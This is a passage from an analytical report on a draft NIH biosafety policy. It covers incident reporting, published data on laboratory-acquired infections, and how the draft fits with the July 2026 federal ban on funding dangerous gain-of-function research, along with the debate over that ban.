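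The 24-hour deadline applies only to the institution. The draft sets no deadline for a laboratory worker to tell a supervisor, or for the supervisor to tell the institution. In 2016, a graduate student at Washington University in St. Louis pricked her finger through two pairs of gloves while working with chikungunya virus at BSL-3. She told nobody until she fell ill, at least four days later. A chikungunya expert told The Intercept that patients carry the most virus one to four days after infection, when mosquitoes could have picked it up from her. NIH should require laboratory staff to report exposures the same day.

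Delay can be worse with a virus that spreads between people. In December 2003, a scientist at a military institute in Taiwan inadequately cleaned up a leak of the SARS virus and then flew to a conference in Singapore while infected. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, World Health Organization investigators found that his laboratory had no protocol for reporting incidents.

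### A needlestick, a broken fan and a lapsed approval

Suppose a technician at BSL-2 pricks her thumb with a needle that contains genetically modified *Staphylococcus aureus*. If a doctor prescribes an antibiotic against the bacterium, the draft policy would require the university to notify NIH within 24 hours. If she only washes the wound and puts on a bandage, the report would normally go to the IBC. The Guidelines require the university to tell NIH immediately in both cases, but not if the strain is unmodified.

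One doctor might prescribe the antibiotic as a precaution while another waits for symptoms, so whether the accident must be reported could depend on the doctor's habits. This is tolerable if the IBC investigates both accidents equally carefully, because it needs to find out how the needle came to prick the technician, which does not depend on the prescription.

If an exhaust fan in a BSL-3 laboratory breaks down and the backup fan takes over, air keeps flowing inward and no virus escapes. The Guidelines do not require an immediate report, because nobody was potentially exposed. The laboratory might still have to report the failure within 30 days as a significant problem. The draft would require notice within 24 hours, because it covers potential releases from equipment failures "even when redundant systems were functioning properly".

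NIH has a good reason to collect these reports. Rocco Casagrande, whose firm Gryphon Scientific has advised NIH on biosafety, told The Intercept that laboratory accidents typically result from "cascading errors", such as a spill that happens when a power cut has disabled the backup fan. If laboratories report the first breakdown, NIH may notice that one type of fan often fails and warn other laboratories before a backup fails too. But if the laboratory is still safe, NIH does not need to know within 24 hours. A report within 30 days would be enough, with faster notice if both fans had failed or anyone might have come into contact with the virus.

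In the third case, a laboratory grows harmless, genetically modified yeast at BSL-1. Its three-year approval expires, and the scientist in charge notices a week later. This is a failure to "maintain IBC approval", so the university would have to notify NIH within 24 hours. Under the Guidelines, most experiments of this kind are exempt and don't need approval.

The draft describes all incidents on the NIH list as ones that "pose a significant risk to human health". The lapsed yeast approval does not, because the yeast is no more dangerous after the approval expires. Such lapses could be common, since the draft would introduce the three-year limit and start requiring approval for many routine experiments. NIH staff could end up spending time on late paperwork that they should spend on infections. The university would also have to publish a report suggesting that its yeast had endangered people.

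Some violations are urgent because they may have put staff in danger, such as growing an RG3 virus without approval or lowering containment without asking NIH. NIH should list violations separately and require 24-hour notice only when the work involves RG3 or RG4 agents, when it needed NIH's own approval, or when someone may have been exposed. Institutions could report other violations once a year. An institution with dozens of them probably has a weak committee, and a yearly total would show that more clearly than dozens of separate forms.

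### The form and where it goes

Institutions can currently report incidents in any format. NIH recommends a template but does not require it. The draft would make a new one compulsory, with four parts:

1. **The institution.** The scientist in charge, any NIH grant, and the dates when the IBC approved the research and reviewed the incident.
2. **The incident.** The Biosafety Level, the type of incident, the biological material and any other agencies that have received a report.
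3. **The narrative.** A timeline, with details of training, protective equipment, departures from procedure, injuries and treatment.
4. **Causes and corrections.** The root cause, the measures the institution has taken, and a timetable for the rest.

For the first notice, institutions would complete as much of the first two parts as they could. NIH also wants reports to use lay language as far as possible and to have no attachments.

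A standard form makes it easier to compare incidents, but the most useful part, the root cause, would be free text. Canada's system is more structured. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) describes standardized forms with mandatory fields and six main types of root cause, such as equipment, training and human factors. Because the causes are categorized, Canada can calculate that human factors contributed to 62% of the confirmed exposures in 2024. NIH could get similar figures by adding a few checkboxes to the fourth part of its form.

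Reports would have to name the scientist in charge. They would identify the injured person only by role, such as "graduate student", and would leave out building names and room numbers. In a small laboratory, colleagues and perhaps future employers could still work out who the injured person was. The redaction rules would otherwise be much the same as those for committee minutes.

The institution would post its final report within 30 days of NIH's final response, and post the response with it. If the incident did not go to NIH, the 30 days would start when the institution finished its own review. Each report would stay online for at least five years. NIH promises only to respond "in a timely manner", so a slow response could keep a serious accident out of public view for months. NIH could fix this by requiring institutions to post a report after 90 days and mark it as awaiting a response.

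Posting minor incidents could take a lot of work. Read literally, the draft would require a completed template, including a root cause, for every mouse bite in covered research at BSL-1. Boston University's *BU Incident Report Summary Q1 2021* (2021) uses a simpler format, a table with one row per incident. One row describes a professor who bruised his collarbone when an incubator door came off its hinge, with no biological exposure. A similar table would be enough for low-risk incidents under the NIH policy.

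### What is known about laboratory accidents

Nobody knows how many people catch infections in laboratories each year. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) published the best-known recent count, *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, in The Lancet Microbe. They searched PubMed, three other databases and the references in the papers they found for reports in English, Chinese and German. They included infections only if the report gave enough detail, and excluded exposures that made nobody ill.

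The team found 94 reports covering 309 infections, eight of them fatal. About 69% of the infections resulted from procedural errors, such as poor technique or the wrong protective equipment, and 7% from needlesticks. Risk Group 2 pathogens caused 81% of the infections, Risk Group 3 pathogens 13%, and Risk Group 4 pathogens 1%. The rest involved pathogens that countries rank differently or do not rank.

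A single *Salmonella* outbreak, linked to teaching and clinical laboratories in 38 US states, accounts for 109 of these infections. Some of the patients were children who lived with someone who worked or studied in one of the laboratories. RG2 pathogens still account for about 71% of the other 200 infections. But more people work with RG2 pathogens than with more dangerous ones, so the percentage does not show that RG2 work is riskier per person.

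These results support NIH's plan to cover unmodified pathogens, because a student can catch natural *Salmonella* as easily as a modified strain. But because the draft is a policy for research, it would not cover ordinary teaching or diagnostic work, and would have done little to prevent the largest outbreak in the review. The draft would still require reports of infections from BSL-2 work, but NIH would no longer receive reports of many exposures that might help explain them.

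Blacksell and colleagues also found 16 escapes of pathogens from laboratories or their containment equipment. Twelve involved RG3 pathogens, which supports stricter reporting at BSL-3. Most escapes caused no known infections, but a leak from a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, led to 10,528 cases of brucellosis, a bacterial disease. An average across the escapes would be meaningless because that leak caused nearly all the known harm.

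A later review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), found many more infections, counting 712 in 250 reports from 2000 to 2024. Research laboratories accounted for 276 infections and eight deaths, and clinical laboratories for 227 infections and five deaths. The review covers only about three more years than the earlier one, so much of the increase probably comes from finding more reports, not from a sudden rise in accidents.

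Reports to NIH give more detail about each accident. Klotz obtained 123 reports covering 2004 to 2017, which described 128 incidents at BSL-3, and attributed 67% of the incidents to human error. Klotz also identified 11 infections that staff had at first failed to detect or report. Some of these are uncertain, because three workers had antibodies to Q fever but their university denied that they had caught it at work. In another case, three researchers developed confirmed or probable tularemia, a serious bacterial disease. They had been working at BSL-2 with what they thought was a weakened strain, but the stock contained a dangerous one.

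Klotz called past reporting to NIH "sporadic" but argued that this should not affect the percentage due to human error, because missing reports reduce the number of human errors and the total by about the same factor. That is true only if people report their own mistakes as readily as they report broken equipment. They may well be less willing to admit mistakes, in which case the true share of human error is higher than 67%.

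### What under-reporting does to the figures

Under-reporting makes every total a minimum and affects some kinds of accident more than others. Journals are more likely to publish a fatal case than a mild fever, so published cases probably exaggerate how severe the typical infection is. Blacksell and colleagues warned of this bias and suggested that their data could be only "the tip of the iceberg". *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* similarly concluded that earlier lists of accidents were all incomplete, partly because they relied on self-reporting.

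A laboratory infection can also be hard to recognize, even for the person who has it. In 2018, a researcher at the Food and Drug Administration caught MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, after working with it, but could not remember any mishap. The next year, a student at the University of Illinois who worked with *Salmonella* blamed her illness on undercooked turkey, and a biosafety officer at first passed that on to NIH as a possible explanation. The university later reported that she had probably been infected in the laboratory. Because the draft covers "potential" infections, institutions would have to report such cases before they were sure of the cause.

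Canada has better data because it requires reports from all licensed facilities that handle human pathogens of Risk Group 2 or above, whether or not scientists have modified them. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,058 people exposed between 2016 and 2024. Only 36 of them, or 3.4%, developed a suspected or confirmed infection. The route of exposure was unknown for 31% of the 36, compared with 10% of the others. Many infections evidently begin with an event that nobody notices, so a rule that relies on people reporting accidents will miss them.

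The Canadian data also give a rough accident rate of 67.5 confirmed exposure incidents per 1,000 active licenses in 2024, based on 71 incidents. This rate does not apply directly to American research, because more than half of the people in the longer study worked in hospitals. A license can also cover a small laboratory or a large one, so the number of licenses is a poor guide to how many people are at risk.

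In the United States, the select agent rules produce the most complete reports, but only for listed agents. In 2023, the Federal Select Agent Program received 215 reports of releases, a term that includes exposures at work. One worker became ill and did not infect anyone else. Few incidents therefore appear to cause serious harm, at least in laboratories that federal inspectors visit.

Under the draft, NIH would publish an annual summary of incidents, but it could not show incident rates because neither the template nor the Biosafety Assurance asks how many people do the work or for how long. A university with 20 reports might be careless, or it might be large and report honestly. The BSL-3 study compared incidents with the hours people had worked in the facility. NIH could ask for a yearly estimate of those hours at BSL-3 and BSL-4, and for the number of laboratory workers at lower levels.

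### Confidential reports of near misses

The draft would create a National Biosafety Data and Safety Analysis Center to collect and study data on incidents and near misses. It would be a Federally Funded Research and Development Center, a type of organization that the government funds but an outside body, such as a university or nonprofit, usually runs. The draft does not say who would run the center, what it would cost or when it would open.

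Institutions could send the center voluntary, confidential reports of near misses, secondary failures and procedural problems. For example, a university might report that a worker almost used the wrong vial because two labels looked alike. The center would remove identifying details and look for patterns. Laboratories have little data of this kind. Klotz noted that Gryphon Scientific had to look to other sectors to understand human error in high-containment laboratories, and that much of the evidence came from transportation, chemical plants and nuclear power.

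To encourage candor, NIH promises not to use voluntarily reported data for enforcement or funding decisions unless the incident caused an infection or a release into the environment. The exception is understandable, because a university should not be able to escape the consequences of an outbreak by reporting it confidentially. But an infection may take days or weeks to appear, so a university that reports a torn glove on Monday could lose its protection on Friday if the wearer falls ill. NIH could keep the original report confidential and base any enforcement on the separate, mandatory report of the infection.

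The promise also binds only NIH. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*, no overarching federal law sets enforceable penalties for biosafety violations outside the select agent program. For a laboratory with select agents, the most serious penalties may therefore come from regulators who have made no such promise. In 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program referred 14 matters to the FBI for possible investigation. The draft also does not specify whether the public could obtain the original reports through a records request.

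The promise of confidentiality would be least useful at BSL-3 and BSL-4, where institutions would have to report "any incident" to NIH and then post the report. That leaves few near misses for the confidential system. Unless NIH narrows that phrase, the center would learn mainly about lower-risk laboratories. The draft also invites reports only from institutions, not individuals, so a technician who thinks a supervisor is hiding near misses would have no way to tell the center directly.

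A confidential channel may also attract few reports. The inspectors general of two federal departments accept confidential reports about safety and security problems with select agents, but they received only one in 2024, according to the program. Their systems are for complaints about possible violations, so the comparison is imperfect, but NIH should not assume that laboratories will use the new center just because it exists. The center could encourage reporting by regularly telling laboratories what it has learned from their reports.

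### Does publicity encourage or deter reporting?

No available study compares reporting before and after institutions began posting their incidents, so the effect of NIH's proposal on reporting is uncertain. The effect probably differs between the two steps of reporting, in which a worker has to tell the institution and the institution then has to tell NIH.

Publicity is likely to help with the second step. In 2015, the University of Minnesota told NIH about four incidents it had failed to report, one of them from 2013. It had discovered the omissions only because a journalist asked its biosafety committee for information. If universities had to post their reports, journalists and local residents could notice when a large university had apparently gone years without an accident.

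Posting NIH's responses would also put pressure on NIH. After the chikungunya infection at Washington University, NIH asked for a thorough investigation and better training, but the correspondence that The Intercept obtained ended there. NIH said it and the university had resolved the matter. The minutes of the university's October 2016 committee meeting do not mention the infection, and the university's biosafety officer said such reports were usually too detailed for the minutes. Under the draft policy, the public could read the report and see what NIH had asked for.

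Publicity could do harm at the first step. The student at Washington University kept quiet even though no public website would have carried the report. A student who expects an account of her mistake to appear online for five years, under her supervisor's name, has one more reason to say nothing, and her supervisor has a reason to discourage her from reporting. Institutions would also be tempted to describe an incident as a minor spill, which generally needs no report.

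Boston University publishes even trivial injuries, but its example doesn't show whether staff report more or fewer accidents as a result. Canada publishes combined statistics from the reports it collects. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) counted 928 reported events between 2016 and 2022, of which 355 were confirmed as involving no exposure. Canadian laboratories evidently report many events that harmed nobody, but the law requires them to report, so these figures don't isolate the effect of publicity either.

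The best compromise is to publish full reports of infections, releases and serious failures, which the public has the strongest claim to know about. For minor incidents, institutions could post a yearly table without the supervisor's name. The IBC would still receive the details, and students would have less to fear from reporting a scratch.

NIH should also plan how it will interpret the first results. The number of reports will probably rise when the policy takes effect, because the policy covers more research and institutions will be more aware of their duties. That rise would not mean laboratories had become more dangerous. A later fall in reported minor exposures would suggest that safety had improved only if infections fell too. If infections stayed the same, the more likely explanation would be that people had stopped reporting their accidents.

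## How does the draft fit with the ban on dangerous gain-of-function research?

The draft policy's rules on approval, containment and accident reports apply to research that someone has already decided to do. The U.S. Government's July 2026 policy applies earlier, when agencies decide what to fund. It bars every federal agency from funding dangerous gain-of-function research, however safe the laboratory.

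"Gain of function" is a much broader term. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) defines it as any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. Such mutations often happen naturally, and many of the ones scientists make are harmless, such as those that make *E. coli* glow. The dispute is about the small share of experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous.

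### From executive order to funding ban

President Trump began the ban in May 2025 with Executive Order 14292, which directed agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy. Within days, NIH stopped accepting grant applications for such research, dropped its plans for carrying out a 2024 policy on risky pathogen research, and told scientists to check their own projects.

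In June 2025, NIH announced in a second notice that it would terminate support for dangerous gain-of-function projects run by foreign entities in countries of concern or in countries without adequate oversight. It would suspend support for all other dangerous gain-of-function projects at least until the new policy was in place.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy approved that policy on July 20, 2026, and the government released it on July 28. It replaces the 2024 policy and three older ones. The older rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens and types of experiment, while the new policy can apply to any biological agent if the research could have certain results. NIH's draft makes a similar change by basing coverage on the risk of the research instead of the technique used. Both require scientists to judge whether the rules cover their work instead of checking a list.

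### What the government may not fund

Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it meets two conditions. The first is that it seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making an agent's effects more harmful;
2. weakening useful immunity or the protection that a vaccine gives;
3. making an agent resistant to useful treatments or harder to detect;
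4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or re-creating an extinct or eradicated agent.

The first outcome includes the creation of mirror organisms, which are hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life.

The second condition is that the research could have "significant negative societal consequences". That means serious damage to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment, such as a surge of patients that stops hospitals from working properly. Dangerous information can cause such damage too, so the ban covers that risk as well as escapes.

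The second condition matters a lot because some of the outcomes are very broad. Taken literally, changing an agent's hosts includes reducing the number of species a virus can infect. Breeding mice that can catch a human virus, so that scientists can test drugs on them, counts as making an animal population more susceptible. Neither is likely to harm society, but the condition requires only that the research "could" do so, and the policy does not specify how likely the harm has to be.

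The policy has a second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which could lead to one of the seven outcomes and seriously harm society. The government may fund this research only after a national body has reviewed it and confirmed that the ban does not cover it.

The line between the two categories is hard to find because the policy does not define "substantial risk". Under the policy, research "has the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. Suppose experts think there is a 10% chance that an experiment will make a virus more transmissible. That is not trivial, so the project needs at least a review. It is unclear whether 10% is also substantial, in which case no agency may fund the project. Mondaq advises institutions to draw the line using procedures they can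 defend later.

The policy is also inconsistent about benefits. Its opening section describes research that nobody should do "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the definition calls for weighing the possible benefits for drugs and vaccines against the possible harm. On its website, the U.S. Government describes the targeted research as posing the highest risks "without commensurate benefits". A scientist studying whether a virus could become resistant to a new drug needs to know whether the drug's value counts in the project's favor.

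### Research abroad

The limits on foreign research go well beyond gain of function. Federal agencies may not fund any life sciences research in a "country of concern", or research outside the United States by an institution or person of concern. Even a wildflower survey in a listed country would be ineligible for funding. The Director of National Intelligence and three cabinet secretaries are to draw up the lists.

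For research in other countries that could threaten health or security, the agency must first assess the risk and check that the foreign institution meets American standards of biosafety and biosecurity. The draft NIH policy could become one of those standards once it is final. A foreign laboratory might then have to follow it to qualify for money from a different agency, which is another reason for NIH to explain how the draft applies to foreign universities.

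### Reviewers and penalties

Each institution must set up an institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with the scientific knowledge to judge this research. It must also appoint an official contact, who certifies that funding applications are accurate. The policy encourages institutions to include local residents and IBC members on the committee but does not require either.

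The policy is unclear about which institutions need the committee. One section requires it only at institutions that propose or support federally funded research with the potential for dangerous gain of function. Another requires it at every institution that receives any federal life sciences funding. Under the second reading, a college with federal funding to study only bird migration would need five experts to review pathogen research, even though it does none.

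The funding agencies are to establish a single national "independent third-party review body". Its members will include government officials and experts in fields such as microbiology, clinical medicine, ethics and law enforcement, and it should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. In an emergency, or for research critical to national security, agencies can ask for a review within 30 days. The body may also audit up to 25% of scientists' declarations that their work falls into neither category. It will not be fully independent, because the agencies that fund the research will set it up.

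An institution that breaks the rules could immediately lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for life sciences funding for up to five years. Grant terms will also make compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay, which exposes institutions to the False Claims Act, which the government uses to recover money obtained through false statements. The penalties cover failure "to recognize and report" unexpected dangerous results as well as deliberate deception. That is harsh when the definition is so unclear that two competent scientists could disagree about whether it covers the same experiment.

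### The deadlines

The policy's main deadlines, counted from July 20, were October 18, 2026, for the national review body and November 17 for the lists of foreign entities and the agencies' guidance to institutions. Institutions have until January 16, 2027, to set up their committees, appoint their contacts and start annual training. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, counted from the release on July 28 instead, which would make each deadline eight days later.

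By early December 2026, the government did not appear to have announced meeting either of the first two deadlines. The policy's opening section gives agencies 180 days for their guidance, but a later section gives them 120, so an agency could argue that it has until January. NIH's notice on the subject, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), uses 120 days.

Delay matters most to scientists whose projects NIH has paused. The pause continues until agencies have issued their guidance and the review body exists, so some of these scientists have probably waited since mid-2025 to learn whether their work is dangerous, potentially dangerous or neither. Delay also hurts institutions, which even on the original schedule would have had only two months to comply with the guidance after receiving it.

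The same universities may then have to reorganize their biosafety programs in 2027, when NIH's new policy could take effect. NIH could save them some work by publishing one set of instructions for both.

### How the two policies compare

| | Draft NIH policy | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent accidental exposure and release | Stop federal funding for the most dangerous research and for certain research abroad |
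| Institutions | Any with NIH funding | Any with federal life sciences funding |
| Their privately funded research | Same rules as NIH-funded research | Monitoring and annual reports, but no ban |
| Biological agent | Bacteria, viruses, fungi and parasites that cause human disease | Microbes, toxins and other infectious material that can harm people, animals, plants, food, equipment or natural resources |
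| Local committee | IBC, with at least two outside members | Institutional review entity, with outside members optional |
| Federal role | NIH decides some questions of containment | National body advises and the funding agency decides |
| Strongest sanctions | Loss of NIH funding or of the Biosafety Assurance | Loss of federal funding, up to five years' ineligibility, False Claims Act liability |

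The different definitions of a biological agent leave a gap for animal and plant diseases. For example, a project to make African swine fever virus spread more easily among pigs could ruin farmers, so the July policy would probably bar federal funding. If a company paid for the project at a university, the ban would not apply. The draft would not require the IBC to review the project either, unless the change could put people at risk. Today the IBC has to review such work if it involves recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids. The select agent rules would still apply, but NIH would have removed the requirement for local review of an experiment the government considers too dangerous to fund. NIH could avoid this by requiring IBC approval for any research that meets either of the July policy's definitions.

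The two policies also conflict over public disclosure. Under the draft, an IBC's public minutes may leave out some security details but must name the scientist in charge and the biological agent. The July policy tells institutions to avoid releasing information that would compromise security and lets the new committees use nondisclosure agreements. A university with a sensitive project would have to work out for itself how much the minutes could reveal.

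A small institution might want to appoint the same people to both committees, and neither policy forbids it. But an IBC mainly considers whether the laboratory can contain a virus, while the new committee must also consider what could happen if the virus escaped or someone misused the results. A good biosafety officer may know little about those consequences.

### One proposal under both policies

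Suppose a virologist wants NIH to fund a study of why a vaccine protects poorly against some variants of an RG3 respiratory virus. She plans to modify the virus.

She must first decide whether the study meets either definition in the July policy, and state her conclusion in writing. If she thinks it might, she and her university's review entity analyze the risks and benefits before she applies. The university's contact then certifies the application. If NIH is interested, she and the committee prepare a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk, for example by replacing some experiments or restricting access to the laboratory. The national body reviews these documents and sends NIH its recommendation.

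If the body concludes that the study is dangerous gain-of-function research, NIH may not fund it as proposed. Better containment alone would not change that, but a different experiment might. If the body clears the study, NIH can award the grant on condition that she follows the plan.

Under the draft, she would also assess the risk of an accident and propose a Biosafety Level, and the full IBC would have to approve the project. Clearance from the national body would not replace that approval. The documents do not specify which review comes first. Having the IBC vote last would make sense, because the national review may change the experiments and therefore the containment they need.

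Once the work begins, the review entity checks it at least once a year, and the IBC's approval expires after three years at most. If the virus unexpectedly becomes more transmissible, the virologist must stop immediately and notify NIH, the contact and the review entity within 24 hours. The draft might not require an incident report, because an unexpected result is not an accident. But the IBC would have to reconsider the containment before she could resume, because its original risk assessment would be out of date.

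If NIH turned her down, she could ask a private foundation to fund the study. The ban would not stop her, even if the national body had found that the study was dangerous gain-of-function research. Her university would, however, have to include the project in its annual report to its main federal funder. The IBC's decision would be the main federally required check on the experiment. The committee could refuse if it thought that no containment would reduce the risk to "an acceptable level", but the draft does not direct it to consider whether some experiments are too dangerous to do anywhere. The final policy should at least require the IBC to find out why the government would not fund the study.

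### Containment for influenza strains the government may not fund

The draft requires enhanced BSL-3 containment for influenza viruses with genes from the 1918 pandemic strain or from certain H5N1 bird flu viruses, including H5N1 strains that spread through the air between mammals. Yet making H5N1 more transmissible is a clear example of what the July policy is meant to stop. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes for Biosafety Now, reads the ban as covering the re-creation of the 1918 virus and the experiments, made public in 2011, that adapted bird flu to spread between mammals.

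The rule is still useful, partly because some of these viruses already exist in laboratories, and storing or studying one safely is a separate matter from making a new one. H5N1 could also evolve in nature to spread between people, and laboratories would then need to know how to handle samples. The draft would cover this case, because it includes strains that doctors have seen spread in people as well as those that scientists have tested in animals. The rule applies, too, to viruses that contain a single gene from one of these strains, and some of those are weaker than their parent viruses. NIH-funded universities may also use private money for research that the government would not support.

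A containment rule therefore does not permit anyone to create the virus. But the draft never mentions the July policy, and a reader could easily take detailed instructions for handling a dangerous strain as a sign that NIH is willing to fund its creation. NIH could prevent this by adding a sentence stating that approval of a containment level does not make research eligible for federal funding.

### The case for the ban and the case against it

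In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya (2026) argued that work with biological agents can be risky even with strong safeguards. According to Nextgov, he based the policy on three principles in a Wall Street Journal article the same day: some research is too risky to pursue; everyone in biomedical research must assess and monitor risks; and researchers, institutions and funders must be accountable for how they do so.

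The first principle matters most because better containment makes an escape less likely but can't rule it out. Past laboratory accidents show that people make mistakes even at BSL-3. If an altered virus could start a pandemic, even a small chance of escape may be unacceptable.

Wain-Hobson reports that Bhattacharya also compared the policy to Enrico Fermi's care in 1942. Before starting the first nuclear chain reaction, Fermi calculated that the chance of blowing up Chicago was zero. The comparison is a good argument for thinking before acting, but it makes the policy look more rigorous than it is. Fermi could rely on well-understood physics, whereas nobody can calculate how an altered virus would spread among people. Under the policy, scientists only have to judge whether a risk is "substantial".

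The main argument for such research is that viruses mutate constantly, so learning which mutations are dangerous lets scientists watch for them and prepare. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime advocate of tighter controls, described this argument in a May 2026 interview with Persuasion. He responds that what scientists learn from one altered virus may not apply to others, and that the knowledge could help someone who wanted to cause a pandemic.

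In August 2026, the Baltimore Sun published a defense of gain-of-function research by W. Ian Lipkin, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, and Baruch Fischhoff, who studies risk and decisions at Carnegie Mellon University. According to long extracts in Wain-Hobson's reply, they called the knowledge it produces essential for detecting, preventing and treating diseases that could become pandemics. They argued that American scientists already have to show great benefits and submit detailed safety plans, and have a personal interest in not infecting themselves. They also warned that when laboratories close, staff leave and expertise disappears.

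Wain-Hobson objects that the two authors confuse gain-of-function research in general with the dangerous kind. He supports research on natural viruses, however deadly. When Andes hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship, for example, scientists already knew from earlier research that it could spread between people, though with difficulty. But he sees no public benefit in making viruses more dangerous, and challenges his opponents to name one diagnostic test, drug or vaccine that came from doing so.

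In 2012 Anthony Fauci, then head of NIH's infectious disease institute, argued that the benefits of the bird flu experiments outweighed the risks because a pandemic was more likely to come from nature. In *The Fauci factor*, Wain-Hobson responds that nobody had done a proper risk-benefit analysis before the experiments, and that virologists have never predicted a pandemic. A coronavirus caused the next pandemic after the experiments.

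Wain-Hobson's challenge is fair, and Lipkin and Fischhoff do not answer it in the passages he quotes. But his claim that the benefits are zero goes further than his evidence, because research can be useful without predicting the next pandemic. Knowing which mutations matter could help health officials decide which of many animal viruses to watch. Funders still need to know whether scientists could learn the same thing more safely from natural or weakened strains. The July policy similarly requires risk-reduction plans to include changes to the experiments that keep the work outside the ban.

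Most critics in other fields have also asked for safer research instead of a ban. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology wants the government to invest in facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the consultant Brenna Doran asked what specific gap another oversight committee would fill. One answer is that institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) decide how to contain research but have little reason to ask whether it should happen.

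Complaints about the wording are harder to dismiss, because some come from people who support tighter rules. Lipsitch said that agencies could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), which reproduces the opening of a Science report. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, said she thought the aim was to discourage infectious disease research of all kinds. Wain-Hobson finds that implausible, since NIH exists to fund such research. But vague rules with heavy penalties could discourage scientists even if the government doesn't intend them to.

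ASM called the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous. Wain-Hobson replies that most of the seven outcomes come from a 2004 National Academies report, so virologists have had two decades to get used to them. But that report proposed its categories as a reason to review an experiment, not to ban it. A broad category does little harm if it only leads to a discussion, but it can stop useful work when it is part of a ban.

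Experts criticized the May 2025 executive order as vague and overly broad as soon as it appeared, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The policy that followed 14 months later has much the same problem. The agencies' guidance is the next chance to fix it. The guidance should include examples of research that the policy covers and research that it doesn't, and the national body should explain its decisions in its annual reports so that scientists can learn from earlier cases.

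### Dangerous research without federal money

The government acknowledges in a footnote to the July policy that it would need new legislation to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research by American organizations. For now, institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, and warned that not doing so may count against them if they later apply for federal money. CITI Program notes that the executive order also calls for a separate strategy on research without federal funding.

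The Risky Research Review Act, a bill before the Senate in 2024, would have given an independent board the power to block federal funding for dangerous life sciences research. Opponents feared it would also threaten much safer research. Biosafety Now's *Lawmakers Must Pass The Risky Research Review Act* rejected that criticism but conceded that the bill would leave privately funded research unregulated. The bill would therefore make the review of federal grants more independent without closing the gap the footnote describes.

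In a New York Times essay in August 2026, the molecular biologist Alina Chan called for a regulator with broader authority and for binding standards from "someone other than the researchers doing the work and the agencies paying for it", according to The Defender's *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research*. Her proposal would cover private laboratories and address the conflict of interest that arises when funding agencies create the review body. Such a regulator would need a clearer definition of dangerous research than the July policy has, because companies could not avoid its rules by turning down federal money.

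Suppliers of synthetic DNA provide another check on private laboratories. Ram (2026) reported that on October 13, 2026, the target of a federal screening standard would change from sequences that resemble listed threats to sequences with dangerous functions.

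## What did those who would work under the rules ask for?

NIH consulted for most of a year before it published the draft. Besides the six regional listening sessions, NIH lists 18 smaller meetings: eleven with associations, companies and other organizations, and seven with IBCs or groups of research institutions. In June 2026, about ten weeks before the draft appeared, members of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) gave NIH their views at the society's annual meeting. People could also comment through an online portal, anonymously if they wished. On the portal's web page, *Have an Idea on How to Modernize and Strengthen the Oversight*, NIH asked in particular which research needed less oversight because it had a good safety record or another agency already oversaw it.

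Comments on the draft were due by October 19. A limited search in early December found none, although organizations may well have filed them. The online form does not display responses, and NIH said only that it "may" post them after reviewing them all. The known requests therefore predate the draft, and a group that got what it asked for could still dislike how NIH did it.

### How far the records can be trusted

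NIH wrote the summaries of the smaller meetings, and most are a page or two long. They list "individual feedback" but do not name the speakers or give the number of people who agreed, so a remark could reflect one person's view or the whole room's. Some summaries contain no opinions. The summary for Lewis-Burke Associates, a government relations firm, describes only what NIH told the audience. Another, on an April meeting with the New England Society for Biomedical Research, lists the topics that members raised with NIH but not what they thought about them.

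Most of the participants were biosafety staff, committee members and administrators. The scientists who would have to fill in the forms took part mainly in ASM's events and in one of three Boston focus groups. ASM, which has 37,000 members, wrote to support the initiative eight days after NIH announced it (ASM, 2025). Its letter welcomed a consultation and isn't evidence of whether ASM likes the result.

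The fullest written response came from the biosafety profession. ABSA International's *9/9/2025 Statement* (2025) put its membership at more than 1,900 experts. The association surveyed biosafety professionals in 2025 and 2026, and its March 2026 letter to NIH includes their anonymous comments. It printed the number of "likes" for many comments, but not how many people took part or what share held each view. The likes are a poor measure of support, because of two nearly identical comments calling for standard rules and more powerful IBCs, one received 12 likes, the most for any comment, and the other received 2.

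The comments that NIH received directly have a similar weakness. ABSA International gave its members three templates and encouraged several people at each institution to comment. That is normal for a campaign, but the number of similar comments does not show how many people reached the same view independently. The records are therefore better evidence of what concerns people had than of how common those concerns were.

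The table sets the main requests beside the draft.

| Request | Does the draft include it? |
|---|---|
| Keep Risk Groups | Yes, but NIH has asked whether to replace them |
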